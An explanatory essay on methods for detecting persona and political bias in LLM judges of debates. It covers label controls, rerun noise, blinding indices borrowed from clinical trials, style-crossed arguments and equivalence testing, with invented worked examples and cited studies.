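Neutrality is also hard to verify, because the developer needs a neutral standard to measure it against. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of models' political values, assumes that every judge model has a political lean. It averages the scores of three judges: Grok-4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. As a check, the judges scored three sample texts on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The left-wing text averaged 50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5.

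The judges nearly agreed on the balanced text, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Either they shared a mistaken idea of the centre, or the text leaned slightly to the left. The scores don't show which, and adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help.

A judge without any beliefs would also be easy to fool. If T9 claimed that no city has ever reduced traffic with a ban, the judge would need some knowledge of cities to doubt it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension for models that support legal decisions, which should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable. Knowledge and opinion are hard to separate in a model because it acquires both from the same training.

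Users don't always want a neutral verdict. Of the judges Radharapu and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B declared the most ties, calling nearly two debates in three a draw. Such a judge is little help to a city that has to decide about a ban, even if the ties make it seem the fairest. Radharapu and colleagues also note that a developer may want a model to take a stand on some disputed questions, for example to follow local law on alcohol.

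### A judge with declared standards

The alternative is to accept that the judge has standards, state them openly and let the user change them. Giovannelli and Kent aimed to do this with CHAL. The user then gets a conditional verdict, such as "the charge wins if restrictions on drivers matter most".

An invented calculation shows how informative this can be. Suppose the judge scores both arguments from 0 to 10 on two standards:

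| Standard | T9, for a charge | K4, for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Few restrictions | 8 | 4 |
| Children's health | 5 | 8 |

If *w* is the weight for few restrictions and 1 − *w* the weight for health, the totals are:

T9: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*

K4: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

The totals are equal at *w* = 3/7, or about 43%. The charge wins if restrictions get more weight than that, and the ban wins if they get less. A council can debate this number in public, whereas a single verdict from a supposedly neutral judge would have hidden the choice of weights.

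However, the judge's hidden opinions remain. If its approval of road pricing raises T9's health score from 5 to 6, T9's total becomes 6 + 2*w* and the threshold falls to 33%. A council that gives restrictions a weight of 40% would then get a charge when it should have got a ban. Nothing in the declared standards would reveal the error. In Zahraei and colleagues' experiment, the models' beliefs affected their scores even though the instructions also declared a standard.

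Writing the standards down can at least make a judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), having judges use an explicit scoring guide reduced two measures of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%. But a judge can apply a one-sided guide consistently, particularly if it wrote the guide itself, so the user has to check the standards as well as the verdict.

A declared standard can also be too vague to determine the outcome. In two of CHAL's ethics-only debates, the Empiricist objected to the claim that moral responsibility implies free will. Both times, it argued that legal systems and philosophers also assign responsibility to people whose choices are fully determined, and the Supernaturalist gave nearly the same reply. In one debate, the judge stressed respect for persons and ruled for the Supernaturalist, 0.8 to 0.3. In the other, it stressed that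 moral rules must be workable for everyone and ruled for the Empiricist by the same margin.

Giovannelli and Kent see this as a real tension within Kantian ethics that CHAL helped expose. A user who needs a decision would have to say which principle takes priority and run the judge several times to see whether the verdict changes.

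## Testing whether blinding removed the bias

To test whether blinding worked, a developer first measures how much persona labels change the judge's scores, then removes the labels and checks for remaining bias. Both stages use saved arguments from finished debates, so the text stays the same.

### Four labels on the same argument

The judge scores each argument under four conditions, each time in a new conversation. For the economist's argument in the car-ban debate, the invented results might be:

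| Label on argument T9 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| True: "libertarian economist" | 6.2 |
| False: "environmental campaigner" | 7.2 |
| Irrelevant: "debater at desk twelve" | 6.9 |

The label effect is still −0.8, but the desk number alone lowers the score by 0.1. The judge may therefore slightly penalise any added label, and only the remaining −0.7 comes from the persona. An irrelevant label should be about as long as a persona label and suggest nothing about the debater's views or ability, so "award-winning debater" would be a poor choice.

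*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used a similar control. Its judges scored research proposals alongside either a list of facts about the proposal or a list of irrelevant facts in the same format. The irrelevant facts affected the results about as much as the relevant ones. Without such controls, the paper would have overstated three of its effects.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested LLM judges under all four conditions, but with summaries instead of debates. Each judge compared a summary by a language model with one by an older kind of program that extracts sentences from the original text. The labels naming each summary's source were absent, correct, swapped or replaced by credible-looking badges that carried no information. The judges adapted substantially to both the labels and the empty badges.

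Tapwal and colleagues also compared the judges' explanations when the verdict stayed the same. An explanation that changes with the label can reveal an influence too weak to change the winner.

The rest of the judge's prompt has to stay the same, including any sample verdicts that show the judge how to answer. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found that results varied by up to 18 points depending on which samples they happened to draw. That was more than the difference between any of the conditions they compared, so a developer who uses sample verdicts should repeat the test with several sets.

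### Why a small effect from the true label is ambiguous

If adding the true label hardly changes the score, the judge may ignore personas, or it may already have penalised the economist for the wording alone.

The false label can help to distinguish these cases. Suppose T9 merits 7.0 points and three different judges score it:

| Judge | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores personas | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
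| Recognises and penalises the economist, but believes a false label | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Recognises and penalises the economist, and disbelieves a false label | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The true label has no effect on any of the judges. The false label reveals the judge that relies on labels, because that judge stops applying the penalty when the economist's name is removed. But the judge that relies on the wording rather than the label doesn't change its results, and neither does the judge that ignores personas. A change under the false label is therefore evidence that a judge reacts to personas, but the absence of a change doesn't show that it is neutral. To detect the judge that relies on the wording, the developer has to change the wording.

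### Separating label effects from random changes

A judge can reach different verdicts on the same debate even when its input doesn't change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often verdicts change between runs when the model version is fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, is zero. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each. On average, two runs on the same pair disagreed 6.4% of the time. All the disagreement came from ten of the pairs, on which two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time.

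In the full study, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer can't assume that one judge's rate applies to another. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

Published flip rates also depend on how researchers count flips. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an average rate of 13.6% for two older OpenAI models, measured as the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. If nine of ten runs favour the economist, that share is 10%. Ayyagari instead measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which in the same example is 9 of 45, or 20%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers and used a higher temperature, so the 13.6% includes position bias as well as randomness.

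Some newer judges give more consistent verdicts across repeated runs. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs on MT-Bench matched the judge's majority verdict 98.9% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.5% for GPT-5.4.

Suppose 9% of verdicts flip when the developer adds persona labels and 6% flip when the same prompt is rerun unchanged. Only the extra 3 percentage points are evidence of a label effect. Studies that compare one blinded run with one labelled run can't make this correction. For example, *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) had Claude choose the 20 most promising drug targets for each of four cancers, with and without the genes' names. The two lists differed by 16% on average, but some of that difference might also have appeared between two runs of the same prompt.

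The excess is not simply the share of debates that the labels decide. Suppose the judge favours the economist with probability *p* without labels and *q* with them. The chance that a labelled and an unlabelled run disagree is:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Two unlabelled runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two labelled runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these rerun rates is:

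*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the average rerun rate from the chance of disagreement between conditions gives:

excess = (*p* − *q*)²

An excess of 3 points could mean that the labels completely reverse the verdict in 3% of debates and don't affect the rest, or that they shift the economist's chance of winning by about 17 percentage points in every debate, because 0.17² is roughly 0.03. The flip rate therefore detects small, widespread biases poorly. If labels lower the economist's chance from 50% to 40% in every debate, they add only one point to the flip rate. The developer should also report how often each persona wins with and without labels, which would show the full ten-point drop.

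The excess is also uncertain. If the 9% and the 6% each come from 1,000 independent comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points. With 200 comparisons each, it runs from about −2 to 8, so the labels may have had no effect.

### Effects that cancel in an average

Because one debater's win is the other's loss, the average change in win rate across both personas is zero however biased the judge is. If labels lower the economist's win rate by ten percentage points, they raise the campaigner's by ten.

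In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, judges picked the best of three blog posts. With ChatGPT as the judge, its own posts lost 24.2 percentage points of the vote when labeled "Gemini", while posts labeled "Claude" gained 17. Because the vote shares add up to 100%, the changes across all three posts average to zero, so reporting only that average would hide every label effect.

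Opposite biases can also cancel out when a judge scores items separately. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored sets 0.30 points higher than in the blind condition when they were labeled as its own, and 0.34 points lower when they were labeled as another model's. The two effects average only −0.02 points.

The blind condition also shows which label changes the scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored sets labelled as their own about 0.3 points above sets labelled as another model's. Compared with its blind scores, GPT-5.5 marked down the "other" sets and barely changed its "own" sets, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked up its "own" sets and barely changed the "other" sets. A developer who compared only the two labels would think the judges had the same bias.

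Results should therefore give the signed effect separately for each combination of judge, persona and topic. Tapwal and colleagues measure movement towards the outcome that a label favours but count any movement away from it as zero. This creates a different problem, because random variation alone will produce a positive average even for a judge that ignores labels.

### Asking the judge to guess the persona

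After measuring the label effect, the developer can test the blinded version. The most direct check for leakage is to show the judge a blinded debate and ask who wrote each argument, with "don't know" as an option. This question belongs in a new conversation, because asking it before the verdict could introduce personas into the judge's reasoning.

Clinical researchers have a standard way to score such guesses, because patients in a drug trial may work out whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. The Bang blinding index comes from Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*. For one group, it is:

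index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

Suppose the judge reads 200 arguments by the economist. It names the right persona 120 times, names the wrong one 40 times and answers "don't know" 40 times:

index = (120 − 40) / 200 = 0.40

An index of 1 means the judge always recognises the persona, 0 is what chance would produce with two options, and −1 means every guess is wrong. Here, a 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.51. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list cut-offs of 0.2 and, less strictly, 0.3 for successful blinding. They call them ad hoc and advise readers to pay more attention to the estimate and its interval.

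The developer also needs the campaigner's index, because a judge may tend to answer "economist" whoever wrote the argument. Suppose the judge reads 200 arguments by the campaigner, attributes 110 to the economist and 50 to the campaigner, and answers "don't know" for the other 40. The campaigner's index is then (50 − 110) / 200 = −0.30. The judge chose "economist" in 75% of its guesses about the economist and 69% of its guesses about the campaigner, so it could barely tell them apart. Most of the apparent leakage in the economist's index of 0.40 therefore came from the judge's tendency to answer "economist".

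The same pattern occurs among patients. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 treated patients believed they had received real acupuncture, as did 36 of the 45 who had received a sham treatment. The guesses hardly depended on the treatment, but the Bang index is 0.50 for the treated group and −0.60 for the sham group, which looks like a failure of blinding. A simpler index avoids this problem by subtracting one group's share of "real acupuncture" guesses from the other's.

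The "don't know" option can hide leakage if the model chooses it whenever it isn't certain, so the developer can ask again and require a guess. In a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, researchers asked undecided patients to guess their treatment. Of those taking the drug, 79 guessed correctly and 86 guessed wrongly, so they showed no hidden knowledge of their treatment.

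A person's score on the guessing test can't stand in for the judge's. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether people and Qwen2.5-72B could identify the author of a scientific paper from its title and abstract, with five candidates to choose from. The model was right 42% of the time and people 11%, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. A judge may therefore recognise the economist in a blinded argument even if the developer can't.

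Researchers disagree about how useful such tests are, even in medicine. The 2010 edition of CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for clinical trials, dropped its request that researchers report how well blinding had worked, citing a lack of supporting evidence and doubts about the validity of such assessments. With LLM judges, the main difficulty is that the test question lists the possible personas. A judge may be able to match T9 to "libertarian economist" when given the choice, even if it had not linked T9 to that persona when it reached its verdict.

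### The same content in each persona's style

A correct guess shows leakage but not bias. To find out whether the wording affects the verdict, the developer can write each argument in both personas' styles and have the judge score all four versions blind. The economist's case in the campaigner's style might read:

> A ban would force a plumber with a van full of tools off the road for no good reason. If drivers have to pay for the space they take up, they will cut pointless trips first.

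And the campaigner's case in the economist's style:

> Exhaust near the market imposes a cost on children every school day. Only a ban would eliminate it, since drivers with a high willingness to pay would continue to pollute under a charge.

The invented scores could be:

| Content | Economist's style | Campaigner's style |
|---|---|---|
| For a charge | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| For a ban | 6.3 | 6.6 |

The economist's style scores 0.3 points lower in both rows, and the case for a charge scores 0.7 points higher in both columns. In the original blinded debate, the scores are 7.0 and 6.6, so the economist wins by 0.4 points instead of the 0.7 expected from content alone. If the content had been only 0.2 points better, the style penalty would have changed the winner.

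The two rows won't always agree. The judge might penalise the economist's style only in the case for a ban, where it sounds out of character. That would suggest the judge is reacting more to the unexpected combination of style and position than to the style itself.

The style effect counts as bias only if the versions are equally good arguments. The developer can check the versions against a list of claims, as with a paraphrase, and have people compare their quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three people rated each of 250 pairs of original and edited texts on a scale where 3 meant equal quality, and every average was within 0.06 points of 3.

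Even a clean style effect doesn't prove that the judge inferred a persona, because the judge may penalize technical phrases whoever uses them. If the penalty appears only in arguments that the judge guessed were the economist's, recognition is a plausible cause. The distinction matters less to a developer who wants fair verdicts, because the economist loses points for its wording either way.

### Showing that a difference is small enough

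If the test finds a style effect of 0.05 points that is not statistically different from zero, the developer still can't conclude that the judge is unbiased. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence, because a small test can miss a real difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before running it, the developer sets a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable in practice. The judge passes only if the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual method checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin:

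90% interval = difference ± 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how far the result would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with a different sample of debates. With a difference of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.04, the interval is:

0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.04 = −0.02 to 0.12

If the developer set a margin of 0.2 beforehand, the judge passes. The interval covers 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, each with a 5% risk of error, one to rule out differences above 0.2 and one to rule out differences below −0.2.

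The next table compares this result with two other invented ones:

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Inside the margin of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.15 to 0.25 | No | No |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Yes | Yes |

With a standard error of 0.12, an ordinary test finds no difference, but the style effect could still be as large as 0.25. With a difference of 0.12, the judge almost certainly has a bias, but it is too small to matter by the developer's own standard. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar case in listeners' ratings of two audio systems. The interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points, so it excluded zero but stayed within the margin of 0.25.

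The margin should depend on how close the debates are. If 12% of blinded debates end with a lead of less than 0.2 points, a bias of 0.2 points could change the verdict in up to about 12% of debates. A developer who finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin and more data. If the style effect varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a standard error of 0.04 requires 400 debates. Running the same few debates many times can't replace a larger set, because it shows only how the judge treats those few.

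Setting the margin after seeing the results weakens the test, since the developer can always find one that the judge passes. Zhang and Yang report which effects their data exclude instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. For one comparison, their data exclude effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more, and readers can decide whether anything smaller would matter. *Relative Bias* (2025), which compares bias between language models, bases its margin on how much a group of baseline models vary. The drawback is that the more the baseline models vary, the more bias the tested model is allowed.

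A judge can also pass because it scores good and bad arguments alike. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. The previous version, 3.1, was much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. A judge like version 3.2 would show almost no label or style effect and would pass an equivalence test. The developer should include some arguments with deliberate flaws and check that the judge scores them lower. The developer should also repeat the whole test whenever the judge's model changes.

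### When a persona changes how well a debater argues

Counting wins can't replace these tests, because a low win rate can have causes other than judge bias. If the economist wins only 40% of blinded debates, the persona may have made the debater argue worse, especially if it had to defend a position that the underlying model rejects.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. The debaters were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without personas. The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked each model for its view several times in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent.

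Every pair of models debated every question, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides of each question. In the second format, the debaters wrote one after the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates and was instructed to stay objective.

The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins:

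chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

When the debaters wrote at the same time, the ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates, and it won 80%.

Carro and colleagues then calculated separate ratings for when a model argued for its own view and when it argued against it. All four models did better when they argued for their own view. In debates with alternating turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both argued for their own view. Its overall rating was still about 100 points lower, mainly because it did much worse when arguing against its own view. A 100-point gap corresponds to winning 36% of debates instead of half.

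However, the judge's own opinion could also explain these results. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating. The researchers take this as a sign that its prior beliefs affected its verdicts. If the judge shared the debaters' views on most questions, a model defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too.

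A separate comparison of single arguments supports this explanation. GPT-5-chat rated arguments that a model had written for and against its own view, without knowing which was which. It found the arguments against the model's view clearer, more relevant and better supported. The debaters may therefore have won more often when defending their own views even though their arguments were no better. But GPT-5-chat has preferences of its own, and it assessed the arguments outside the debate, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

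A low win rate alone does not show persona bias. An economist persona could lose because the model argues badly for positions it rejects, or because the judge disagrees with those positions no matter who defends them. It could also lose because of the speaking order. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

The developer can test these causes one at a time. If the economist wins 40% of debates without labels and 38% with them, the labels account for only two percentage points. The style-crossed test measures the effect of wording, and having each persona defend both sides measures the effect of the position. If the economist still loses more often than the campaigner when both defend the same positions, and neither its label nor its style lowers its win rate, it probably argues less well.

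### Which parts of the protocol remain untried

Researchers have tried most of these checks on language models, but separately and on other tasks:

| Check | Closest test so far | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels | Tapwal and colleagues, on summaries | The same conditions with opposing persona labels in a debate |
| Rerun noise | Ayyagari, on chatbot answers | Subtracting it from the verdict flips that persona labels cause |
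| Guessing test | *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, on authors of papers | A judge's guesses about debaters' personas, scored with the Bang index |
| Style-crossed arguments | Mahbub and Feng, who exchanged the reasons given for two answers | Two positions, each written in two personas' styles |
| Equivalence test | *Inside the Unfair Judge*, on the quality of edited texts | Blind scores for different personas, with a margin set beforehand |

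No published study appears to have used the Bang index on an LLM judge, so its cut-offs come only from trials with people. Nobody knows whether an index of 0.2 is harmless in a judge that can detect much fainter clues than a patient.

The lack of a style-crossed test is the most important gap, because no other check here could detect a judge that recognises the economist by its wording and ignores every label. Chae and colleagues ran a related experiment that varied the labels instead of the style. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite 90 research proposals to make their styles more alike, then labelled each as the judge's own or another model's. The "own" label still raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But the experiment didn't test whether style affects a judge when there are no labels, and the researchers name stylistic cues as an open question.

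The missing tests would take more work than money. Scoring 400 arguments five times under each of four labels would take 8,000 judgments, about half of the 14,882 that Zhang and Yang collected. It would be harder to write 400 pairs of arguments that differ in style but not content, and to find people to check them.
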